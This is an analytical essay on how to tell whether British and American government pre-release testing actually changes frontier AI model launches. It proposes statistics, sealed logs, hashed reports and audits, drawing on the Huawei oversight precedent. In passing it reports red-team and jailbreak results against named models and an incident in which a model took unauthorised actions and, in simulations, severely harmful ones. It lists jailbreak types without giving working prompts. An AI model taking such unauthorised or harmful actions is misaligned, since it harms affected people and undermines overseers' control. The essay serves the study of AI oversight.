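Models that don't undergo the British tests should also launch closer to their planned dates, since the developer has fewer results to wait for and fewer reported flaws to fix. But a US review or internal testing can still delay a launch. OpenAI gave internal testing as its reason for withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra during the gap.

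Finally, people should find more serious flaws after launch in models that the institute did not test. This is the easiest outcome for outsiders to observe, but the number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, so few people could report flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public, and within three days the government had imposed export controls after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Fable 5 had been through British and American testing, so a simple count of reported flaws would make the tested model look worse. It would be fairer to have one team spend the same number of hours attacking each model after launch.

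Anthropic has published a measurement of roughly this kind, in which an automated attacker had up to 400 calls to each model and attempted tasks such as deploying ransomware and stealing data. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. If the safeguards depended on a new round of British testing for each release, Fable 5.1 should have done worse.

But Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards in Fable 5.1 and designed the new model's cyber safeguards to block the same risky exchanges, except that Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. Any weakness that UK AISI had helped to fix in Fable 5 may therefore have stayed fixed in Fable 5.1. The newer model could have benefited from British testing without going through it, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

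### Why the gap is weak evidence

The August incident may be another case in which testing influenced the next model. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic later ran simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. If UK AISI's findings prompted part of this improvement, they influenced a model that British testers had not seen. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the incident became public, so much of the improvement probably came from earlier work.

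US testing is a bigger problem for the comparison. Since the White House wanted American testers to go first with every new frontier model, no model in the table is a clear example of a release without government testing. At best, the gap could show what UK AISI adds to American testing. If CAISI and UK AISI tend to find the same flaws, removing one would change little, even if removing both would change a great deal.

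Private testing also continued. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not build a working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks as they had for Fable 5. This makes the two models easier to compare, but it also means that private testers might have caught some of the flaws UK AISI would have found.

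Developers also had little reason to stop preparing for government tests. The reported request would only have postponed British testing, and the gap lasted weeks. Companies kept their safety staff and still expected American testers. Even a perfect comparison would therefore miss most of the effect of expecting a test.

The reasons for the gap may also have been related to risk. The White House request is the most promising candidate for a natural experiment, because officials did not choose models according to their results. But no one has published the date of the request, and the request may not explain why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the August incident. It had let the institute test Mythos 5, even though that model, like Mythos 5.1, was available only to selected US organisations. If Mythos 5.1 was kept from UK AISI because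 of concern about how Mythos models behave in cyber tests, then it missed the test because of its risk.

UK AISI's own pause looks more like the move from Little Rock to Dallas, because it reduced the testers' capacity for every developer at once. But it covered only one category of tests and ended after about two months. It also overlapped with the American request, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

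A difference-in-differences design could help estimate the effect of the request. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are reported to have received it, while UK AISI had expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. A researcher could track late changes to safeguards at all three companies, then compare the shift during the gap at OpenAI and Anthropic with the shift at Google DeepMind. The researcher would need several launches by each company before and during the gap, and access to the companies' internal records.

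### Four releases are too few

With so few cases, chance alone could produce a large gap between tested and untested releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers make late safeguard changes before 10 of 20 tested releases and one of four untested releases. The rates are 50% and 25%, but they would be equal if developers had made late changes before just one more untested release.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if testing has no effect and only chance determines which releases go untested. Of the 24 releases, 11 had late changes. There are 10,626 ways to choose four releases from the 24, of which 715 include no release with a late change and 3,146 include exactly one. The one-sided probability is therefore (715 + 3,146) / 10,626, or about 0.36.

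Even if none of the four untested releases had a late change, the probability would still be about 0.09, above the customary limit of 0.05. If the true rates of late changes are 50% and 25%, a researcher needs about 50 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of a result below that limit, but UK AISI studied just over 30 systems in its first two years.

The four models that the British testers missed or may have missed are not fully independent cases either. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day, so a single company decision could have affected the safeguards of both.

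A probability of 0.36 does not show that testing has no effect, because a sample this small would usually fail to detect a real one. The result is still some evidence of an effect, and a likelihood ratio measures its strength. Suppose the rate of late changes is known to be 50% with testing and is either 25% or 50% without it. The probability of exactly one late change in four untested releases is 0.42 if the untested rate is 25%, and 0.25 if it is 50%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, which would raise a starting probability of 0.30 that testing increases the rate from 25% to 50% to roughly 0.42.

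The probability of necessity for a single release is even harder to estimate from such data, because it depends on the same uncertain rates.

### Jailbreaks that take longer to find

One can also compare newer models with older ones. The British government's claim that safeguards became about 40 times harder to break comes from such a comparison in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The testers took two unnamed models released six months apart and looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each one answer requests about biological misuse. For the older model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique. For the newer one, the testers had to invent an attack, which took more than seven hours.

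The difference is large enough to suggest a real improvement in the newer model's safeguards. But UK AISI tested both models, so the comparison doesn't include an untested one. The institute wrote that the progress came after several companies added new safeguards, including OpenAI's method for training models to reason about safety rules and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It also mentioned greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Government testing was probably part of those efforts, but so was the developers' own testing.

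UK AISI's other measurements make testing alone an even less likely explanation. For one model, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. The time needed to break biological safeguards also differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies. UK AISI had tested all of these systems and found universal jailbreaks in each. It attributed the differences mainly to how much effort companies had put into building, testing and deploying their defences.

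In results from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This makes it less likely that models become harder to jailbreak simply because they become more capable, and more likely that deliberate work on safeguards caused the improvement. It does not show whether a government finding prompted that work.

To isolate the effect of testing, one would need to compare similar companies that adopted similar classifiers at about the same time, when only some of them gave UK AISI access. The testers would also have to keep their methods constant, because the time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If its experts now use this technique, they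 may find jailbreaks faster even in models whose safeguards have improved.

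## Telling quiet influence from influence that is claimed but absent

Too few releases have gone untested for comparisons between tested and untested releases to settle much, so most judgements about a single release still depend on what people say about it. There are four possible situations, because testing either changed the release or did not, and either someone claims it did or no one does.

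| Situation | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Testing changed the release, and someone claims it | A product, and usually a vague statement that testing helped |
| Testing changed the release, and nobody claims it (quiet influence) | A product, and perhaps a line confirming that testers had access |
| Testing changed nothing, but someone claims it did (claimed but absent influence) | A product, and usually a vague statement that testing helped |
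| Testing changed nothing, and nobody claims it did | A product, and perhaps a line confirming that testers had access |

Outsiders do not see what the company would have released without the testing, so they can know whether someone has claimed that the testing changed the release, but not whether the claim is true.

In January 2026, for example, a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had assessed xAI's Grok for harms before launch. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute "actively works with labs to improve safeguards when vulnerabilities have been identified", according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). Narayan could have given this answer if UK AISI had never tested Grok, if it had found nothing wrong, if xAI had ignored its findings, or if those findings had greatly improved the product.

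### Why cheap claims all sound alike

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. A vague claim about secret testing is almost always cheap talk, because nobody can show that it is false. A specific claim can be more informative, but only if the speaker has an incentive to tell the truth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a speaker gains 10 points when readers believe a specific account of a flaw and its repair. If the account is false, someone exposes it 40% of the time, and the speaker then loses 50 points. Inventing an account therefore loses an average of 20 points to exposure, more than the 10 it gains. An honest speaker who gives details loses only 3 points, perhaps because the developer dislikes the publicity, and so gains 7 overall. If a vague claim earns 2 points, honest speakers will give details and the others will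 stay vague, so readers can tell them apart.

Secrecy can undo this. If confidentiality means an honest speaker loses 9 points for giving details instead of 3, the speaker gains only 1 point overall and does better with a vague claim. Readers then see the same vague claim whether or not the testing had any influence. If secrecy also cuts the chance of exposure from 40% to 5%, a false account loses only 2.5 points on average, and inventing details becomes worthwhile. Credulous readers cause a similar problem, because if they rewarded vague claims with the full 10 points, nobody would have a reason to be specific.

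Readers can tell real influence from absent influence when someone makes a specific claim that others could refute, provided that someone who knows the facts is free to speak. If a developer names a jailbreak and gives the date of the fix, the testers could contradict a false account, but they may stay silent to protect their access to the next model.

A claim is also more credible if making it would hurt the speaker more when it is false than when it is true. A 300-page system card takes a lot of work to write, but it takes just as much whether or not government testing mattered, so that work doesn't make the claim more credible. By contrast, a developer has little reason to admit falsely that its own tests missed a serious flaw.

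A record made before anyone knew the outcome is the most reliable of the three, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. If a plan the developer wrote before the government's report has the model launching with the flaw, that plan is good evidence whatever the company or the testers say later.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy may help make voluntary testing possible. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish only a selection of its results. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its security measures, which include limiting staff access to what they need to know and using code names for each main developer and each pre-release test. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that developers highly respect the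 institute and "that is why it has early access".

Demanding proof that testing influenced a release could give outsiders better records, but it could also make the tests less useful and reduce their influence. An engineer may show testers a half-finished safeguard, and admit doubts about it, because the conversation will stay private. If every finding could later be used as evidence that the company's own tests had failed, its lawyers might review each message, and the company might delay handing over the model or withhold it.

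This argument is serious because developers can withdraw access whenever they like, but there is little public evidence for it. The minister credited respect for the institute rather than secrecy, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with UK AISI after describing its findings publicly in 2025.

The American framework for cyber testing has a different defence. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that detailed cyber benchmarks could give attackers a roadmap for improving their own systems. A columnist at Semafor argued that the framework is really meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If so, the testing can succeed without changing any release. But NIST named product improvement as one purpose of CAISI's agreements, so it is reasonable to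 ask whether CAISI has achieved it.

### Why secrecy makes failure invisible

The opposing argument is that nobody can hold a testing body to account if no evidence could show that it had failed. When safeguards improve, the body can claim some of the credit, and when a released model causes harm, it can say that the release was the developer's decision.

The problem is especially acute for UK AISI because it relies on persuasion. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the institute considered a serious risk for weapons of mass destruction. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan cited procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents, but named no power to stop a release. If the institute can only persuade, the public needs a way to find out how often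 it succeeds.

Even the Semafor columnist accepted that secrecy does not inspire confidence, noting that governments do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars. Campus Technology wrote that customers, researchers and smaller developers cannot easily tell whether the government applies its rules consistently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly reviewed a draft of the framework and sent the White House joint comments.

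Publication would also help the outside groups that leading laboratories already use to test their models, as the Office of Senator Ted Budd pointed out in its letter about CAISI. But ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Freedom of information law has not made the testing framework fully public. The administration released 132 pages about it in September and later declined to produce key documents. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

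The two sides are mostly arguing about different information. The strong reasons for protecting a working jailbreak or a set of test questions apply much less to the number of findings, the dates of fixes, or whether a safeguard passed a second test. Publishing these details could still embarrass a developer, but the British government has published this kind of information about a company before.

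### What Britain published about Huawei

In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to check its equipment for British networks, under an arrangement with the UK government. Huawei owned the centre, but its roughly 40 permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre and reported on it annually. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government and the telecoms industry.

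Leiter and Vieira (2019), in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei Vulnerabilities*, called the 2019 report of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board the most detailed public expression of concern by any national government about flaws in Huawei's products. Every board member, including those from Huawei, agreed to the next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), which had no confidential annex. In it, the board named types of flaw, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, and it followed up on repairs in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

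| Problem | Position at the end of 2019 | Position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws in fixed-line access equipment | Huawei had patched them on time, but had added a command that disabled other protections, and had not fully rewritten the code as the NCSC required | Huawei had fixed them all and rewritten some of the code |
| An outdated operating system | Huawei and the network operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards | They had dealt with another 35%; 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and 25% remained |
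| Flaws the centre reported during the year | Huawei had generally fixed them effectively | Huawei had fixed them all |
| General software quality | Serious and systematic defects remained | No overall improvement |

The board also gave evidence about the baseline, writing that Huawei had not identified the operating system problem itself and that repairs to the networks began only 18 months after the NCSC raised it. An outsider could therefore see who found the problem, whether the company already knew about it, and how quickly it responded. AI developers' system cards rarely include all three facts.

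Counting fixes can overstate how much testing improved a product. Huawei repaired every flaw the centre reported in 2020, but its products were no better overall by the NCSC's standards. Similarly, a developer could fix every jailbreak UK AISI reports while the institute continues to find new ones just as easily.

The board's figures showed that the number of flaws reported to network operators rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and some badly written components, rather than to Huawei's products getting worse, and wrote that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working. That may well be right, but officials could also have presented a fall as a success. Testers should therefore say in advance what result would count as a failure.

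The centre could report publicly without revealing everything. In 2019 it delayed giving even Huawei the full details of one nationally significant flaw so that British organisations could protect themselves first. Huawei continued to cooperate despite years of harsh public criticism.

However, Huawei had more reason to cooperate than an AI developer does. It wanted to sell equipment to British network operators, and the government treated the centre's work as one of the conditions for its presence in their networks. OpenAI and Anthropic can sell their models in Britain without UK AISI's approval. A developer might also be wary because cooperation did not stop the government from deciding in July 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks, although that decision followed American sanctions and the oversight board had no part in it.

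### A log written before the government reports

Before it sees the government's results, the developer could log its planned launch date, the safeguards it intends to use, and every known flaw with a date for fixing it. Comparing the log with the finished release would show which changes the developer had already planned.

The log cannot show what the developer's staff would have found later on their own. To estimate that, the developer could keep one team of testers unaware of the government's findings and have them continue attacking a frozen copy of the model until launch. This would not delay repairs, because engineers would fix the reported flaws in the real product in the meantime.

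A developer that wanted to look competent could fill the log with vague entries such as "possible weakness to encoded text" and later claim to have known about almost anything. Each entry should therefore include prompts that reproduce the flaw. A developer that wanted to please the government could leave out known flaws so that the testers appeared to discover them. It could also enter an unrealistically early launch date to exaggerate the delay, or a late one to hide it.

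UK AISI and CAISI could ask for a log in their agreements with developers, but a developer could refuse. Parliament or Congress could make the log compulsory. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release. A law that addressed these gaps could also require the log.

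### Sealed findings

The testers could publish a hash of each report on the day they finish it. A *hash function* calculates a short string of characters from a document. Changing even a comma produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. The testers would publish the report itself perhaps two years later, when the flaw it describes is no longer dangerous. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the testers had not altered the report. The testers should add a long random number to each report before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the text of a short finding and check the guess against the string.

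A sealed report proves what the testers had written by a certain date, but not that the finding was new to the developer. The developer should therefore seal its own log in the same way before it receives the report.

Testers could cheat by sealing many documents and opening only the flattering ones. To prevent this, they could number every document in a public register and commit to opening all of them on fixed dates. If a report is still too dangerous to publish on its date, an auditor with security clearance could open it instead.

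The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could start by sealing documents it already produces. It says that it reviews and approves its experiments and draft reports before it begins work with a model, a practice it calls *preregistration*, and that the drafts include the kinds of headline statement it expects to make. Sealing these drafts would also make it harder to redefine success after seeing the results. The institute could publish the strings that seal them without revealing anything confidential, but it might need the developer's consent to open the reports.

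### Yearly counts

The public numbers about government testing mostly measure activity. Narayan's figure of "over 30" tested models, for example, does not show how many findings were new or how many led to fixes. More useful yearly figures would be the number of findings reported, the number new to the developer, and the number fixed before launch.

Suppose government testers report 60 findings in a year, 24 of them are new to the developers, and developers fix 15 of the 24 before launch. The testing may then have kept up to 15 flaws out of released models, although the developers might have found some of these in time anyway. This count would miss known flaws that developers had planned to fix after launch but fixed earlier because of the government's report, so a fourth figure would be needed for those. Adding the developers' own totals would also allow the overlap calculation that estimates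 how many flaws nobody found.

Testers could inflate the counts by reporting one jailbreak as ten, and developers could call a flaw fixed after blocking a single prompt. Counting only distinct weaknesses, and only fixes that pass a second test, would make both harder to do. Because there are so few developers, a yearly figure might also reveal which company had the most flaws, so the published figures may have to combine companies or years.

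The British and American governments could publish such totals themselves, subject to their agreements with developers, and legislators could press them to do so. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could also ask developers and UK AISI separately for the same four numbers, and investigate any large difference. On 13 October 2026 it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with UK AISI, and then heard from the institute, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

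### An auditor with clearance

An auditor with security clearance could read the government's report, the developer's log and the engineers' messages, and then publish only a conclusion. This would give the strongest evidence about a single release, because the auditor could ask why a manager changed a date or a safeguard.

An AI auditor could approve every procedure without asking whether a test had changed a release, if its terms of reference were similar to those for Huawei's centre. Security-cleared staff from the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year. They found that Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests in 2019 and six of nine in 2020. They also found that three reports in 2019, all on low-impact problems, had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the network operators. But their task was to check whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's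 headquarters. The oversight board had excluded the quality of the technical testing and the merits of the whole arrangement from the audit.

A developer could also influence an audit by choosing and paying the auditor, withholding messages, or deciding which models the government tests. In a related case, the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed in 2021 that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined.

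Public auditors, such as the National Audit Office in Britain and the Government Accountability Office in the United States, could examine the testers' records, but would normally need the developer's consent or a new law to see its files. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. CAISI is part of that department, so the auditors would have a conflict of interest if they also had to judge CAISI's influence.

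### One release from plan to audit

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 15 October. On 20 August, before it knows of any government test, it seals its release plan. The testers ask for the model on 1 September. On 27 September the developer seals a second log that lists 11 known flaws and includes signed customer contracts confirming the launch date. The next day the testers seal a report with five findings and send it to the developer. One of the developer's teams continues to attack a frozen copy of the model without seeing the report.

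| Finding | Developer's log | Separate team | Result | Did testing change the launched model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher jailbreak | Known, fix due 5 October | Not needed | Fixed 4 October | No |
| Role-play jailbreak | Known, fix due 30 October | Not needed | Fixed 10 October | Very likely |
| File-upload flaw | Not listed | Found it on 8 October | Fixed 2 October | Probably not |
| Split-request jailbreak | Not listed | Did not find it | Fixed 14 October, launch moved to 17 October for a second test | Probably |
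| Translation jailbreak | Not listed | Did not find it | Developer considered it minor and left it | No |

The developer fixed the file-upload flaw four days after receiving the report. If it had relied on its separate team and worked at the same speed, it would have fixed the flaw on 12 October, still before the planned launch. Testing brought that fix forward by ten days but did not change what the public received. The role-play jailbreak was not new, but without the report the developer would have launched the model without fixing it.

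The yearly counts would record five findings, of which three were new to the developer and two of those three were fixed before launch. The number of safeguards that testing changed in the launched model is probably also two, but they are not the same two. The count includes the file-upload flaw, which the developer would probably have fixed before launch without the testing, and leaves out the role-play jailbreak. Simple counts can therefore be roughly right for a programme but wrong about a particular flaw.

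The influence of government testing is less certain for the split-request jailbreak than the table may suggest. The separate team might have searched less carefully because it knew the government had already tested the model, or an outside researcher might have reported the flaw by 15 October. The influence on the two-day delay is easier to establish because the customer contracts show that the original date was firm.

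The two logs also show a change that no finding can explain. Suppose the developer made its classifier stricter between 20 August and 27 September. It may have done so because it expected the test, but the logs show only when the plan changed. An auditor would have to look for the document that proposed the stricter setting and check the reason given.

The auditor should also check the logs against a random sample of the engineers' internal tickets from before 27 September. If the sample included a ticket about the split-request jailbreak, the developer had known of the flaw and left it off the list, and the testers would lose credit for discovering it. If the sample revealed no such omissions, the auditor could report, without describing any jailbreak, that government testing probably changed two safeguards and delayed the launch by two days.
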